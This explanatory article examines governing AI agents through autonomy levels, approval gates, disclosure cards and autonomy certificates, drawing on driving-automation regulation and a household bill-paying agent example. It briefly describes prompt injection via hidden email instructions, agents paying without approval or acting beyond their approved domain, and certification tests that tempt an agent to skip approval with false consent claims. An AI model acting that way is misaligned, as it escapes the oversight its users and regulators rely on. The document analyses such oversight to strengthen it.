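# Graduated autonomy and standardised disclosure as ways to govern AI agents

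## What graduated autonomy and standardised disclosure mean

An AI agent is a software system, built on one or more AI models, that plans and takes actions through tools, over several steps, towards a goal someone has set. Governments, researchers and companies have proposed governing agents through graduated autonomy and standardised disclosure. Under graduated autonomy, the actions an agent may take depend on the risk of each action and on the agent's level of autonomy, a step on a defined scale of how much a human takes part in its work. Under standardised disclosure, the companies that build or deploy agents report the same facts about every agent in the same format, so that others can compare the agents and check the claims. Both ideas predate AI agents. Engineers drew up a scale of human and machine control for undersea robots in 1978, and researchers proposed a standard form for documenting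 AI models in 2018.

### What an agent is, and why acting matters

Researchers and companies do not agree on a definition of an AI agent. *Defining AI Agents* (Lassiter and Bent, 2026) gives two company definitions. OpenAI defines agents as "systems that independently accomplish tasks on your behalf", while Anthropic's definition is based on the model directing its own process and tool use. The *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), from Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), starts from features that most agents share, namely some independent planning, deciding and acting over multiple steps towards a user's goal. Most of the definitions collected in the OECD's *The agentic AI landscape and its conceptual foundations* also mention some degree of autonomy, without specifying how much.

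Suppose a family uses an agent to manage its bills and travel. The agent can read the family's email and bank statements, pay from the current account, and book flights and hotels with a stored card. In March one of the parents asks it to keep the bills paid and to get the four of them to a wedding in Lisbon in June for under €1,500. Over the following weeks the agent opens invoices, matches them to payees, compares fares and books the trip, mostly while nobody is watching.

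If the agent misreads the invoice, it pays the wrong company. A chatbot built on the same model could make the same mistake, but the parent would only see a wrong figure and would have to send the money themselves. One error can also cause others, so that a mistaken wedding date leads to a wrong flight, then a wrong hotel booking, then a cancelled school pickup. Because the agent reads email from strangers, a fraudster can also hide instructions in a message and hope that the agent follows them, an attack known as prompt injection.

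People also have less chance to step in. Yoshua Bengio, a computer scientist and a chair of the International AI Safety Report, contrasted chatbots with agents that work alone for hours or days. "Having AIs that are more autonomous means less oversight," he said in MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *When Autonomous AI Tests the Limits of Oversight*. The agent also deals with people who never chose to use it. An airline that receives its order or a landlord who receives its payment doesn't know whether a person checked it first.

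### Capability, action space and autonomy

Developers can vary an agent's capability, action space and autonomy separately, though arguments about agents often conflate them. Capability is what an agent is able to do, whether or not anyone allows it. The action space is the set of actions available to the agent, which depends on its tools and its permissions on those tools. Autonomy is how far its developers have designed it to act without its user's involvement. Terms vary across the literature. IMDA also calls the action space "capabilities", and some academic authors call something close to it "agency".

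The family's agent may be capable of renegotiating the mortgage. If it has no access to the lender's website, renegotiating is outside its action space. If it has access but must ask a parent before sending each message to the lender, its action space is wide but its autonomy is low.

Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025), in *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, treat autonomy as a choice that developers make, not an automatic result of better models. They describe one agent that can only call a calculator but runs unsupervised in the background all day, and another that has many tools but repeatedly stops to consult its user. The second can do far more but has less autonomy. Safin and Balta (2026), in *Autonomy and Agency in Agentic AI*, give public-sector equivalents. One is a powerful system that updates official records only when an official triggers each step, and the other is a monitor that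 scans new legislation without supervision but can't alter official records. Household equivalents are an agent that has full access to the bank account but asks before every payment, and a simple program that watches the inbox day and night but can only post reminders on the family calendar.

Employers treat staff in much the same way. A new accountant may be able to approve a large payment and still need a manager's signature. *Separating Capability from Permission* (Zheng, Dong and colleagues, 2026), written mostly by engineers at ExxonMobil, applies that practice to software by rating each agent twice, once for what it can do and once for what the company allows. One of the team's systems finds and repairs gaps in drilling data. It could run the whole job from a stated goal, but the company keeps a person supervising because a bad repair can corrupt other systems that use the data. Another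 answers engineers' questions about oil wells, drawing on some 20,000 field reports a year. It could carry out tasks under supervision, but the company lets it only give advice because a wrong choice of equipment is hard to undo once a crew has installed it in a well. The two cases show that a company can allow an agent to do less than it is able to, but they don't measure how much harm this prevents. The paper leaves a wider evaluation to future work.

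### Limiting an agent in advance

Graduated autonomy is meant to limit harm before it occurs. Its most common device is the approval gate, a point where an agent must stop until a human agrees to the next action. The family might let the agent pay the electricity company without asking, require approval before it pays anyone new or buys a non-refundable airline ticket, and bar it from borrowing money at all.

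These rules apply to kinds of action, so one agent can work at several levels of autonomy in one afternoon. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) argues that the right level for each class of task is the one at which expected harm and the cost of review balance. Paying a €90 electricity bill to a known payee carries little expected harm, and checking it every month takes some of a parent's attention. A first payment to a new account could lose the month's rent, so it is worth a minute's review. The balance is hard to find because a family can estimate the time a review takes much better than the chance of fraud.

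Whether an action can be undone matters a great deal, and Safin and Balta point out that this depends on the action, not on who authorised it. A parent's approval makes somebody answerable for a payment but doesn't make the money easier to recover. They also distinguish fixed checkpoints, where the agent always stops, from escalation, where the agent decides when to ask. Escalation interrupts people less, but it relies on the agent to notice problems, and an agent fooled by a forged invoice won't notice anything wrong with it. With fixed checkpoints, people who approve dozens of requests a day stop reading them.

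### Letting others see what they are dealing with

Standardised disclosure informs people who cannot inspect the agent themselves. Before handing over the bank login, the family wants to know whether the agent can send money abroad and who has tested it. An airline or a bank wants to know whose agent is using its website and what the agent is authorised to do. An authority investigating a series of mistaken payments wants to find every household that uses the same product.

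Standardised disclosure usually takes the form of a short document with fixed headings. In *Agentic Explainability at Scale* (2026), participants from industry asked for cards that would work like a nutrition label, listing an agent's owner and developer, risk assessment, connected tools and systems, expected behaviour and autonomy level. Developers already publish system cards, which report how they tested a model or agent and what risks they found. The similarly named Agent Card is instead a machine-readable file that describes an agent's capabilities to other software. It is part of the Agent2Agent protocol, an open standard for communication between agents.

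Agent Cards show why graduated autonomy needs disclosure that somebody can check. A provider can sign a card cryptographically, which proves who issued it and that nobody has altered it since. According to *We Have All the Cards* (2026), the signature does not establish that the card's claims are true or safe. If a company advertises that its household agent never pays a new payee without asking, the family cannot test that claim, and an update could remove the safeguard without their noticing. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (2026) offers graduated assurance as a partial remedy. The company states its claim in a fixed form, and increasingly rigorous and independent evidence can then support it, from the company's own tests up to an outsider's. The reliability profile also lapses when the agent changes materially.

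Disclosure without limits does not restrict what an agent can do. If a card accurately states that the agent can empty the current account unattended, the agent can still empty it. The information helps only if someone acts on it, such as a family that picks another product or a bank that refuses the agent's payments. People do act on documentation of AI models to some extent. *What's documented in AI?* (2024), an analysis of about 32,000 model documents, found that documentation had a moderate effect on how often people downloaded a model. But other buyers' choices do not protect a household that never read the card.

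Graduated autonomy and standardised disclosure depend on each other most when one party sets an agent's limits and another runs the agent. ExxonMobil can assign autonomy levels to its own software and enforce them through its own reviews without publishing a report. A family using an unfamiliar company's product cannot conduct such reviews, so it has to rely on public disclosure.

### Who sets the level, and with what force

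Either measure can take the form of voluntary guidance, certification or a legal duty. No authority punishes those who ignore voluntary guidance, such as IMDA's framework or companies' internal schemes. Guidance can still become binding through contracts. IMDA advises organisations that buy agents to ask vendors for disclosures about capabilities and data handling, and a vendor that agrees to this in a contract must provide them.

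In certification, an independent body examines the agent and vouches for a stated claim about it. Feng and colleagues propose autonomy certificates, in which a third party would state the highest level at which a given agent may run in a given setting. A certificate's reliability depends largely on the examiner's independence and access, and it covers only the version examined. If the household agent gains a tool for trading shares, it needs to be examined again.

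A legal duty binds everyone within its scope, usually with a penalty for breaking it. A legislature could require a human decision for some types of action, require developers to publish test results, or require companies to register or file their agents with an authority before or during use. These forms are easy to combine. For example, a statute can make a certificate a condition of sale.

Several parties may help set an agent's level of autonomy. Suppose a bank buys the household agent from a software company and offers it to its customers. The software company, as provider, may leave out foreign transfers altogether. The bank, as deployer (the party that puts the agent to use), may require approval for any payment above €500. The parents, as users, may lower that threshold to €100. The state may forbid an agent to take out a loan in anyone's name without a human decision, whatever the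 other three prefer. As a rule of thumb, IMDA says users should not be able to give an agent more authority than they hold themselves, so a teenager with a capped card cannot authorise the agent to spend past the cap.

The parents, the provider and the state each have a reason to be involved. The parents know how much loss they can bear, but they see only their own agent's mistakes. The provider can see failures across all its customers, but it gains when people use the agent more. The state can protect outsiders such as the landlord, though it must write one rule for millions of different households.

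### Where the two ideas come from

The best-known scale of shared control comes from Sheridan and Verplank's *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators* (1978), an MIT report on remotely operated underwater vehicles. Fully autonomous robots for such work did not exist, so the two engineers listed ten intermediate arrangements. In the condensed version usually reproduced, the computer offers no help at level 1, suggests one option at level 4, and carries out its suggestion at level 5 if the human approves. At level 6 the human has a limited time to veto, at level 7 the computer acts and then reports, and at level 10 it decides everything and ignores the human. For the Lisbon flights, level 5 is an approval gate, and level 6 is a message that the agent will book at noon unless someone objects. In *Beyond Cooperative Robotics* (2011), Johnson, Bradshaw and colleagues object to much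 of what others built on the scale. They note that the original table concerned "a single elemental decisive step", which later authors stretched to whole systems, and that almost any machine counts as fully autonomous if its task is defined narrowly enough. The objection applies to an agent that takes hundreds of steps, and it favours setting a level for each action over giving the household agent a single number.

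Standard documentation for AI models goes back to *Model Cards for Model Reporting* by Mitchell, Wu and colleagues (2018), a group mostly at Google, who presented it at a conference in January 2019. Researchers had discovered only after commercial face recognition systems were in use that they made far more errors on darker-skinned women. Mitchell and colleagues proposed that every released model come with a model card, a record of one or two pages covering its intended uses, the uses it does not suit, the data behind its tests, and its results for different groups of people. They borrowed from datasheets for electronic components and warning labels on food and toys. They also wrote that the card should not oblige companies to reveal proprietary methods, which left each company to decide how much to disclose. The practice spread widely, but *Autonomous Research Agents* (2026) cites an index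 of developers' openness on which average scores have fallen as the commercial stakes have risen. A model card also leaves out most of what matters about an agent, such as what it has the power to do. The family's agent, which can spend the rent, and the calendar program, which can only post reminders, could run on the same model and have the same card.

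## Driving automation: an earlier use of levels and mandatory reporting

Regulators of road vehicles already use both tools. They use a vehicle's level on a scale of automation to help decide where it may drive itself, and they require companies to report crashes and failures in a common format. SAE International, an association of engineers, published the scale in 2014 as standard J3016 and later revised it with the International Organization for Standardization.

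### Six levels and the conditions they apply to

*Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (SAE International, 2021) divides driving into steering, controlling speed, and watching the road and responding to it. It defines each level of automation by which of these tasks the system does and who takes over when it can't continue.

| Level | Steering and speed | Watching the road | Taking over when the system can't continue | Conditions |
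|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0, no automation | Driver | Driver | Driver | No set limits |
| 1, driver assistance | System does one, driver the other | Driver | Driver | Limited |
| 2, partial | System | Driver | Driver | Limited |
| 3, conditional | System | System | User, when the system asks | Limited |
| 4, high | System | System | System | Limited |
| 5, full | System | System | System | Wherever a typical driver could drive |

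Automatic emergency braking leaves a car at Level 0, since it acts only for a moment. At Levels 1 and 2, the driver has to watch the road throughout, because the system will miss some hazards. At Level 3, the person may stop watching. A Level 3 traffic-jam feature does all the driving in slow traffic, but someone in the driver's seat has to stay ready to take the wheel when the car alerts them. A Level 4 motorway feature also alerts its passenger before the exit, but if the passenger is asleep, it brings the car to a safe stop by itself.

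At Levels 1 to 4, a system works only within its operational design domain, the conditions its maker designed it for, such as certain road types, weather, speeds or places. A level means little without the domain, since a Level 3 system for open roads in bad weather is much harder to build than the Level 4 driverless shuttles that airports have run on closed tracks for decades. The domain is the nearest equivalent of an agent's action space, though it limits the conditions in which a car acts, not the kinds of action it can take. In this comparison, the shuttle resembles an agent that runs unsupervised all day with only a calculator.

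SAE International offers its J3016 scale as a vocabulary rather than a safety rating. The scale imposes no requirements, and a higher level doesn't mean a better system. The maker assigns the level according to what it designed the system to do, and no set of tests can conclusively confirm it. A prototype intended for Level 4 is a Level 4 system even while a test driver supervises it. A person who falls asleep while using a Level 3 system still has the formal role of being ready to take over. Levels apply to individual features, so one car may offer Level 1 cruise control, Level 2 motorway assistance and Level 4 parking.

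### How law turned levels into permissions

California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) draws its main line between Levels 2 and 3. Its regulations for commercial use, *Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles*, define an autonomous vehicle as one that meets SAE's definition of Level 3, 4 or 5. Companies need a permit to run these vehicles on public roads, but not for cars that only assist a driver.

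Since makers assign the levels, a company could try to avoid the permit by describing its system as Level 2. The California DMV has some discretion to disagree. Its *Final Statement of Reasons*, which explains the latest changes to the rules, lists makers' demonstrations, other regulators' reports and media sources as evidence the department may use to classify a vehicle.

In California, a company must test with a safety driver, then without one, before it can apply for commercial deployment, according to the California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026). Under the rules adopted in April 2026, makers of ordinary cars must complete 50,000 test miles in each testing phase, and makers of heavy vehicles must complete 500,000. They must also submit a safety case, a structured argument that the hardware, software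 and operations are safe. According to a paper from the California Assembly, 36 companies have permits to test with a driver, but only six have permits to test without one.

A deployment permit covers a stated domain, and the company must certify that its vehicles cannot drive themselves outside it. Seven kinds of change need new approval, including a different SAE level, a new type of road, a new area, different operating hours and a top speed more than 15 miles per hour higher. For an ordinary car, approval requires an updated safety case and another 25,000 test miles. A new version of the driving software alone is not on the list, although the software determines how the car behaves.

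The department also has considerable discretion. It grants a deployment permit if testing convinces it that the system poses no "unreasonable risk", a term the rules don't define, as the law firm Covington points out in *California's New AV Rules Open Door to Heavy-Duty Deployment* (2026).

In the United Kingdom, who is liable for bad driving depends on whether the car is driving itself. Interface's *An Autonomy-Based Classification* (2025), a policy brief, describes how the Automated Vehicles Act 2024 shields the "user-in-charge", the person in a self-driving car, from criminal liability for the way it drives. The authorised company behind the system is responsible for those offences instead. Under an earlier Act, from 2018, which covers civil claims, insurers compensate victims quickly and can then recover the money from the manufacturer or software developer. Responsibility can return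 to the person, provided the car gives enough time and warning. Interface proposes shifting liability for AI agents in a similar way as their autonomy increases.

### What companies must report

Since 2021 the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US federal road safety regulator, has required named manufacturers and operators to report crashes involving driving automation systems. The current version, NHTSA's *Third Amended Standing General Order 2021-01* (2025), covers crashes in which the system was running during the crash or the 30 seconds before it, so a crash is still covered if the system hands back control just before impact.

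For Level 2, companies must report only crashes in which someone is killed or taken to hospital, an air bag deploys, or a pedestrian, cyclist or other vulnerable road user is struck. For Levels 3 to 5, they must also report crashes in which a vehicle is towed, any crash likely to cause more than $1,000 of damage, and some that cause less. They must report serious crashes within five days and lesser ones monthly. A company can be fined up to $27,874 per violation per day for late or untruthful reporting.

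NHTSA's *Standing General Order on Crash Reporting* explains why these reports are a poor basis for ranking companies. Companies don't have to state how many vehicles they run or how far those vehicles travel. Some makers' cars transmit crash data almost at once, while other makers learn of a crash only if the owner contacts them, so a maker with better equipment can appear to have more crashes. Companies may also ask NHTSA to withhold the written account of a crash and whether the car was inside its domain, which are often the details that best explain the crash.

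Raw crash counts can be misleading, as California's figures show. Vehicles run by the robotaxi company Waymo were involved in 536 of the 572 autonomous-vehicle crashes on the state's dashboard for 2026 up to 19 November, according to *California to Waymo* (2026) in Land Line, a truckers' association publication. But Waymo also does most of the driving. The California Assembly paper reports that Waymo vehicles drove 61.5 million miles over a period starting in 2023, while California DMV's *Autonomous Vehicle Permit Holders in California* (2026) records just over 9 million miles of test driving by all companies in the year to November 2025. Involvement in a crash also doesn't establish fault.

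Researchers can learn more from the reports if they find mileage data elsewhere. The Los Angeles Times, in *California DMV bars Waymo from driving on freeways* (2026), analysed the federal data and found that Waymo's crash rate per million miles was falling. Meanwhile, the number of accidents involving its cars in Los Angeles had tripled in a year as the fleet grew. CBS News' *California DMV expands permitted areas for Waymo robotaxis* (2025) reports Waymo's claim, based on the company's own data, that its cars have 91% fewer serious-injury crashes than human drivers. NHTSA uses the reports mainly to alert its investigators to crashes that deserve a closer look. Before 2021 it received such notices late and inconsistently.

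Until 2026 California also required companies to report disengagements, the occasions when a test vehicle left autonomous mode. The count included precautionary takeovers, so a company that told its test drivers to step in early would report more disengagements. Testing on quiet roads would lower the count. The California DMV dropped the requirement because it had not produced "meaningful safety insights". Companies now report system failures, stranded vehicles, hard braking and miles travelled.

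The new measure of failures also has a weakness, because it counts a test driver's takeover only if a malfunction prompted it, and the company is the first to judge whether one did. Counts of how often people override an AI agent will have a similar weakness, because they depend on the user's caution as well as the agent's mistakes.

### Misreading partial automation

A Level 2 car steers and brakes by itself, so a driver can easily conclude that it needs no supervision. The term "self-driving" adds to the confusion, and SAE International advises against it because people apply it both to cars with no driver and to cars that automate only part of the task. California bars manufacturers from advertising a vehicle as autonomous, or using wording likely to make a reasonably prudent person believe it is, unless the vehicle meets the legal definition and its maker holds a permit. Under California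 DMV rules, people who buy or lease an autonomous vehicle must also accept an agreement about its capabilities and restrictions before they first use the system.

These rules show that officials are concerned, but not how many drivers misunderstand their cars. The evidence of confusion among companies is firmer. NHTSA found that some had reported Level 2 systems as automated driving systems, the category for Levels 3 to 5, and some had reported automated driving systems as Level 2. Some of these may be clerical errors, but they suggest that car buyers could also struggle with the distinction.

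### Withdrawing permission in steps

In November 2025 the DMV extended Waymo's permitted area to the whole Bay Area, Sacramento and nearly all of Southern California. Waymo began carrying passengers on the state's freeways the same month, according to Engadget's *Waymo is pausing all freeway rides*. In spring 2026 its cars repeatedly failed to recognise closed ramps and construction zones. Waymo paused freeway rides in May, recalled nearly 3,900 vehicles in June and returned to the freeways in July.

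The fixes were not enough. On 5 November 2026 three Waymo cars drove into a closed construction zone on US 101 near Burlingame. The next day another tried to get past highway patrol vehicles that were slowing traffic in San Francisco. On 11 November the DMV barred Waymo from operating or testing driverless cars on any California freeway. *Waymo suspends all driverless taxi rides on freeways after ban in California* (Kelety, 2026) reported that the department had found an "imminent hazard to public safety". Waymo then also suspended its freeway rides in other states. Its cars kept running on California's city streets, including more than 1,000 in Los Angeles.

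The DMV barred Waymo's cars from freeways but did not change their level of automation, so they still drive on city streets with nobody at the wheel. Its rules also allow it to cut a fleet's size or hours, or to require a test driver in the car. If it finds an imminent hazard, it can act immediately, and the company can then request a hearing. CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents* reports that Waymo must show that its cars can detect and respond to construction zones and emergency vehicles before they can return to the freeways. The DMV can also go further, as it did when it took away both the driverless testing permit and the deployment permit of Cruise, another robotaxi company.

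Neither required mileage nor crash reporting would have caught this problem. Waymo had driven more than a thousand times the 50,000 miles that a testing phase now requires, though much of that was on city streets. Waymo says the construction-zone incidents involved no collisions or injuries. If so, they would not have triggered a federal crash report. California's newer rules fill part of this gap. Since July 2026, police officers who see an autonomous vehicle break a traffic rule have been able to issue a notice, which the company must pass to the DMV within 72 hours.

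### How far the analogy with AI agents holds

A road vehicle has a bounded task. J3016 excludes the choice of where and when to travel from the driving it classifies. The family's household agent makes such choices all the time, like which flight to buy or whether a hotel is close enough to the wedding. A car company can describe the conditions its vehicles are designed for by roads, weather and hours, but an agent that reads email and browses the web may meet almost anything, including a stranger's instructions.

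Stopping is also simpler for a car than for an agent. A Level 4 vehicle in trouble can pull onto the shoulder, but an agent that halts midway through booking the trip may leave the family with non-refundable flights and nowhere to stay. Agents also have no obvious equivalent of the mile as a measure of exposure. Setting a hundred calendar reminders is not comparable to transferring the month's rent once, so even an honest count of an agent's errors would be hard to turn into a rate.

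The institutions also differ. California's DMV already licensed drivers and registered vehicles before it had to regulate robotaxis, and police officers can watch the cars on public roads. General-purpose agents have no such licensing body, and most of their mistakes happen out of public view. Interface acknowledges that vehicles have a narrower scope than agents, but argues that responsibility should follow control in both cases.

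The best reply is that many agents are narrow. ExxonMobil's system for repairing drilling data does one job on known records, and the company can count its runs and check its repairs. A provider could also write down and enforce a domain for an agent that pays only existing payees, from one account and up to a fixed sum. If the agent stops, the bill stays unpaid until a parent deals with it. A regulator could approve a general-purpose agent one task at a time, allowing it to pay bills before it can book travel, much as California approves road types, areas and hours separately.

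This works only if the agent cannot leave its approved domain. That is hard to guarantee for an agent with a web browser and a stored card, because it can use the tools that pay the electricity bill to buy almost anything else. Even a well-enforced domain can contain situations that its designers handled badly. Waymo's cars had permission to use the freeways where they drove into the construction zones.

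## Five levels of agent autonomy and the proposal for autonomy certificates

SAE International's levels of driving automation divide the driving between a car and the person in it. In June 2025, Feng, McDonald and Zhang of the University of Washington published a comparable scale for AI agents. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* defines five levels by the user's role: operator, collaborator, consultant, approver or observer. The paper also proposes autonomy certificates, in which an independent body would state the highest level at which an agent may run.

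### What the user controls at each level

The researchers illustrate the scale with an agent that can operate a computer, browse the web, run code and write documents. Its user wants to understand how generative AI has affected the US economy since ChatGPT came out in 2022. The model, tools and request stay the same at every level, and only the user's role changes.

At level 1 the user is an operator, who plans the work and calls on the agent for help with parts of it. When the user opens a search engine, the agent suggests queries. It summarises a report on request and offers code when the user starts to analyse a dataset. It may propose an action, but it acts only once the user agrees. Feng and colleagues recommend this level for high-stakes expert work and for people who want to learn a skill themselves.

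At level 2 the user is a collaborator. The agent drafts a plan, which the user edits directly. In the example, the user delegates the reading to the agent but handles the hypotheses and data analysis, and both add their findings to a shared document. When a paywall blocks an article, the agent reports this and the user decides to skip the article. The user can rewrite the agent's contributions or take over its tasks at any time, for instance if it starts citing references that don't exist.

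At level 3 the user is a consultant. The agent plans and does most of the work, and asks the user for expertise and preferences, such as which strand of the literature to explore further. The user can pause the agent, comment and request changes, but may have no way to edit its output or take over. In the example, the user wants to see the research questions before any data analysis, so the agent removes the analysis from its plan.

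At level 4, the user is an approver. The agent consults the user only when it is stuck, needs a password or is about to do something consequential. The user can list in advance the actions that need approval. The agent displays its plan but doesn't wait for comments. In a research task, for example, it chooses its own datasets, skips articles it can't open, and proposes a short bulleted report for the user to accept or reject. A level 3 agent might have asked what kind of report the user wanted.

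At level 5 the user is an observer. The agent works around every obstacle and delivers a finished report with its own analysis and charts. The user can read the agent's activity logs, but their only control is an emergency off switch.

Feng and colleagues define the user as whoever makes the initial request, human or AI. If the family's household agent asks a specialist agent to find hotels, the household agent is the specialist's user and could act as its approver. An agent's level on this scale therefore doesn't guarantee that any human is involved, which is a serious gap for a rule meant to keep people in charge.

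*TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026) uses the scale to sort companies' internal agents by risk, Singapore's voluntary framework also uses it, and researchers graded 30 products on it for the AI Agent Index.

### Autonomy as a design choice

The scale depends on Feng and colleagues' central claim that developers can choose an agent's autonomy separately from its capability. The research example is hypothetical, so it shows that such a choice makes sense, but not that a real agent would stay at the level its developers chose.

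ExxonMobil's engineers make this choice in practice. In the process that Zheng and colleagues describe, reviewers first rate what a system can do, which caps the autonomy they may allow. A system that can only give advice cannot get permission to act. The reviewers then choose a lower level if the company cannot accept the risk. If the risk is too high even at the lowest level, the team has to redesign the system. Zheng and colleagues criticise the Washington scale for lacking such a procedure. It describes what an approver does, but it doesn't help a bank decide whether its payments agent needs an approver or a collaborator.

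Feng and colleagues also use the distinction to criticise AI companies' safety frameworks, some of which set risk thresholds by what a model can do alone, such as earning its own revenue. A level 5 agent might cross that threshold while a level 4 agent does not, because it stops for one approval. If a user would readily give that approval, the two agents are about equally risky. The argument also implies that a low autonomy level provides limited safety, because requiring approval can catch an agent's mistakes but does not protect against a user with bad intentions.

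### Issuing and renewing a certificate

An autonomy certificate would be a digital document tied to the agent's technical specifications (such as its model, prompts and tools) and its environment. Feng and colleagues suggest that government bodies such as the UK AI Security Institute, nonprofits such as the evaluator METR, or private companies could issue certificates.

A developer would first submit a working copy of the agent for private testing, together with an autonomy case. An autonomy case is a structured argument, with evidence, that the agent operates at a stated level and no higher. The idea comes from the safety case, which California now requires of driverless-car companies. A developer seeking a level 4 certificate for a travel-booking agent might set the objective that the agent never pays without approval, and offer logs from thousands of test bookings as evidence.

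The certifying body would then run its own private tests. If the agent met the objectives, the body would issue a certificate for the level in the autonomy case. If not, the developer could revise the agent or the case and try again. The agent's metadata would include the certificate, so that other developers and agents could read it. Developers could use it to decide which agents work well together. A group of only level 1 agents would all wait for instructions, while a group of level 5 agents might communicate so little that people would struggle to correct them.

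If the agent's specifications or environment changed, the developer would have to repeat the procedure, although the certifying body could complete it faster if the change was minor. Feng and colleagues don't define "minor", and the definition would largely determine the workload, since developers often edit prompts and replace models. Because prompts count as part of the specification, the proposal as written is stricter than California's rules for driverless cars, which don't require new approval for an update to the driving software alone.

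*Soei* (2026), a proposal for coding agents, relies on continuous checks instead. An agent reaches a level for a class of tasks when its test results meet a set standard, and drops to a lower level automatically if a model upgrade or evidence from live use pushes a measure past its limit. This would catch problems sooner than a renewal procedure, but an outside certifier would need constant access to the agent's records.

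Someone would also have to decide what an agent may do while its certificate is suspended. *From Logic Monopoly to Social Contract* (2026) notes that re-certification, emergency revocation and fallback procedures during a suspension still lack a formal protocol. If the family's agent had its certificate suspended after booking the flights to Lisbon but before booking the hotel, the family would need to know whether the agent could still book the hotel.

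### Measuring autonomy by the help an agent needs

A certifier would also need a way to check the autonomy level a developer claims. Feng and colleagues sketch an "assisted evaluation", which measures how much help an agent needs to succeed, rather than how often it succeeds, as ordinary benchmarks do. A person, or another AI system playing the user, stands by to help during the test and records every contribution.

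1. Choose a set of tasks and a pass threshold, T.
2. Run the agent on the tasks with no user involvement. If its pass rate is at least T, assign level 5.
3. Otherwise, run the tasks again and let the user give the help typical of level 4, such as approvals and rejections.
4. If the agent still falls short, add the help typical of level 3, then of level 2, then of level 1, until the pass rate reaches T.
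5. Use the records of the successful round to assign the level.

If s(k) is the pass rate with the help available at level k, the procedure in effect assigns the highest k for which s(k) ≥ T. In an invented example, a travel agent attempts 50 bookings and the certifier sets T at 80%.

| Round | Help available | Bookings passed | Pass rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | None | 31 of 50 | 62% |
| 2 | Approvals and rejections | 37 of 50 | 74% |
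| 3 | The same, plus preferences and expert advice | 42 of 50 | 84% |

The agent first reaches the threshold in round 3, so it receives level 3. A certifier who suspected this could begin at level 3, then run one round at level 4 to confirm that the agent fails with less help.

The agent's level depends heavily on the threshold T. With the same results, a threshold of 70% would put the agent at level 4, and a threshold of 60% would put it at level 5. At level 5, it would count as fully autonomous even though it failed 19 of 50 bookings when working alone.

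### Needing help and asking for it

The assisted evaluation measures the least help an agent needs to succeed, but a certificate has to show that the agent won't act above its level, which is a different property.

Suppose the developer of the travel agent switches to a better model, and the agent now passes 42 bookings with no help. Its level rises from 3 to 5, although the developer did not change when the agent consults the user. The evaluation has measured capability, which Feng and colleagues wanted to separate from autonomy.

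The opposite error is more dangerous, because an agent that makes mistakes without asking the user could receive a reassuringly low level simply for performing badly. The original agent failed 19 bookings when working alone. In some it may have stopped and waited for a user, and in others it may have paid for the wrong flight, but both count as failures and lower its level.

The two properties come closer together if software outside the model blocks every payment until the user approves it. With no user present, the agent can't complete a booking, so it can't reach level 5. But an inspector could confirm this by testing the block directly. Feng and colleagues accept inspection of an agent's code as a preliminary check but object that it misses how the agent and its user interact.

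*Delegation Rights* (2026) argues that certification should test whether an agent completes a task within its authorised limits and leaves a record that others can review. Certification should also be specific to the task, so that permission to compare products doesn't include permission to pay for them. For the travel agent, a certifier could create situations that tempt it to skip approval, such as a fare that expires in two minutes while the user is away, or an email falsely claiming the user has already agreed.

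Measures for such a test already exist. Lassiter and Bent describe a compliance score, the share of tasks in which an agent breaks none of a defined set of rules, and a risk score, the rate of violations multiplied by their average severity. If the travel agent broke a rule in 4 of 200 tasks, its compliance would be 98%. If two of those violations were minor, with a weight of 0.25, and two were serious, with a weight of 1, the average severity would be 0.625 and the risk score 0.0125.

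Even if the agent never paid without approval in 300 independent tests, its true rate of unapproved payments could still be as high as about 1%, at the 95% confidence level. That estimate assumes that the tests resemble real use, which is doubtful when fraudsters are looking for situations that the certifier missed.

No organisation appears to have issued an autonomy certificate or published a trial of one. The closest work, *Toward Pre-Deployment Assurance for Enterprise AI Agents* (Tuan and Sanyal, 2026), proposes a "Trust Certificate" tied to one version of an agent. It would cover the agent's permitted actions, subject area, rules it must never break, applicable regulations and autonomy level (L0 to L3). An agent complies only if every step stays within these limits. In one example, a financial compliance agent may report suspicious transactions but may not approve loans or tell customers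 about the reports. Agents with more autonomy would face more test scenarios and a higher pass mark, whereas the assisted evaluation uses a single threshold.

Tuan and Sanyal's pilot tested how well their method generates test scenarios, but not whether certified agents cause less harm. It produced 1,800 scenarios for four regulated industries and checked them against 125 regulatory requirements. The scenarios covered 48.3% of the requirements, compared with 33.1% for a common method that builds tests around imagined customers. The method's advantage over simply prompting a model to write scenarios was not statistically significant after correction.

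The paper also describes a trial run at a Vietnamese bank, where an agent that screened new customers missed two matches with a UN sanctions list. Pre-deployment tests revealed that the cause was a rule that dropped accents from Vietnamese names. This case shows that testing before release can find a serious fault, but not how many faults the tests miss.

### One travel agent on four scales

A certificate's level also depends on the scale used to assign it. One example is an agent that searches for flights and hotels, chooses among them, fills in the booking forms and asks its user only before it pays.

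Besides the Washington scale, a certifier could use ExxonMobil's scale of allowed autonomy, which runs from A1 ("hands on") to A5 ("mind off"). The research firm Gartner (2026) recommends that companies sort agents into four levels: observe, advise, act with approval and act autonomously. In *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance*, Kasirzadeh and Gabriel (2025) adapted SAE International's levels of driving automation into a scale from A.0 (no autonomy) to A.5 (full autonomy).

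| Scale | Travel agent's level | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Feng and colleagues | 4 of 5 | It involves the user only for a consequential action |
| Zheng and colleagues | A3 of A5 | The user approves the payment, and the other steps are mostly reversible |
| Gartner | Between 3 and 4 of 4 | Level 3 requires approval of every action; at level 4 people don't review individual decisions |
| Kasirzadeh and Gabriel | A.3 of A.5 | It does most tasks alone but relies on the user for critical decisions |

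ExxonMobil reserves A4 for agents whose individual actions nobody approves while they work, so requiring approval for payments alone keeps the travel agent at A3. The Washington researchers expect such requirements at level 4. A law that placed extra duties on agents "from level 4" would therefore cover the travel agent on one scale and exempt it on the other. Sending passport details to a hotel without asking, for example, could also disqualify the agent from A3, because nobody can reliably undo that.

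Because of this gap, a company that follows Gartner's advice would have to either add an approval for every booking form or apply the controls Gartner recommends for fully independent agents, including continuous monitoring and circuit breakers that halt the agent. Gartner itself warns against governing all agents alike, because that restricts simple agents too much and autonomous ones too little.

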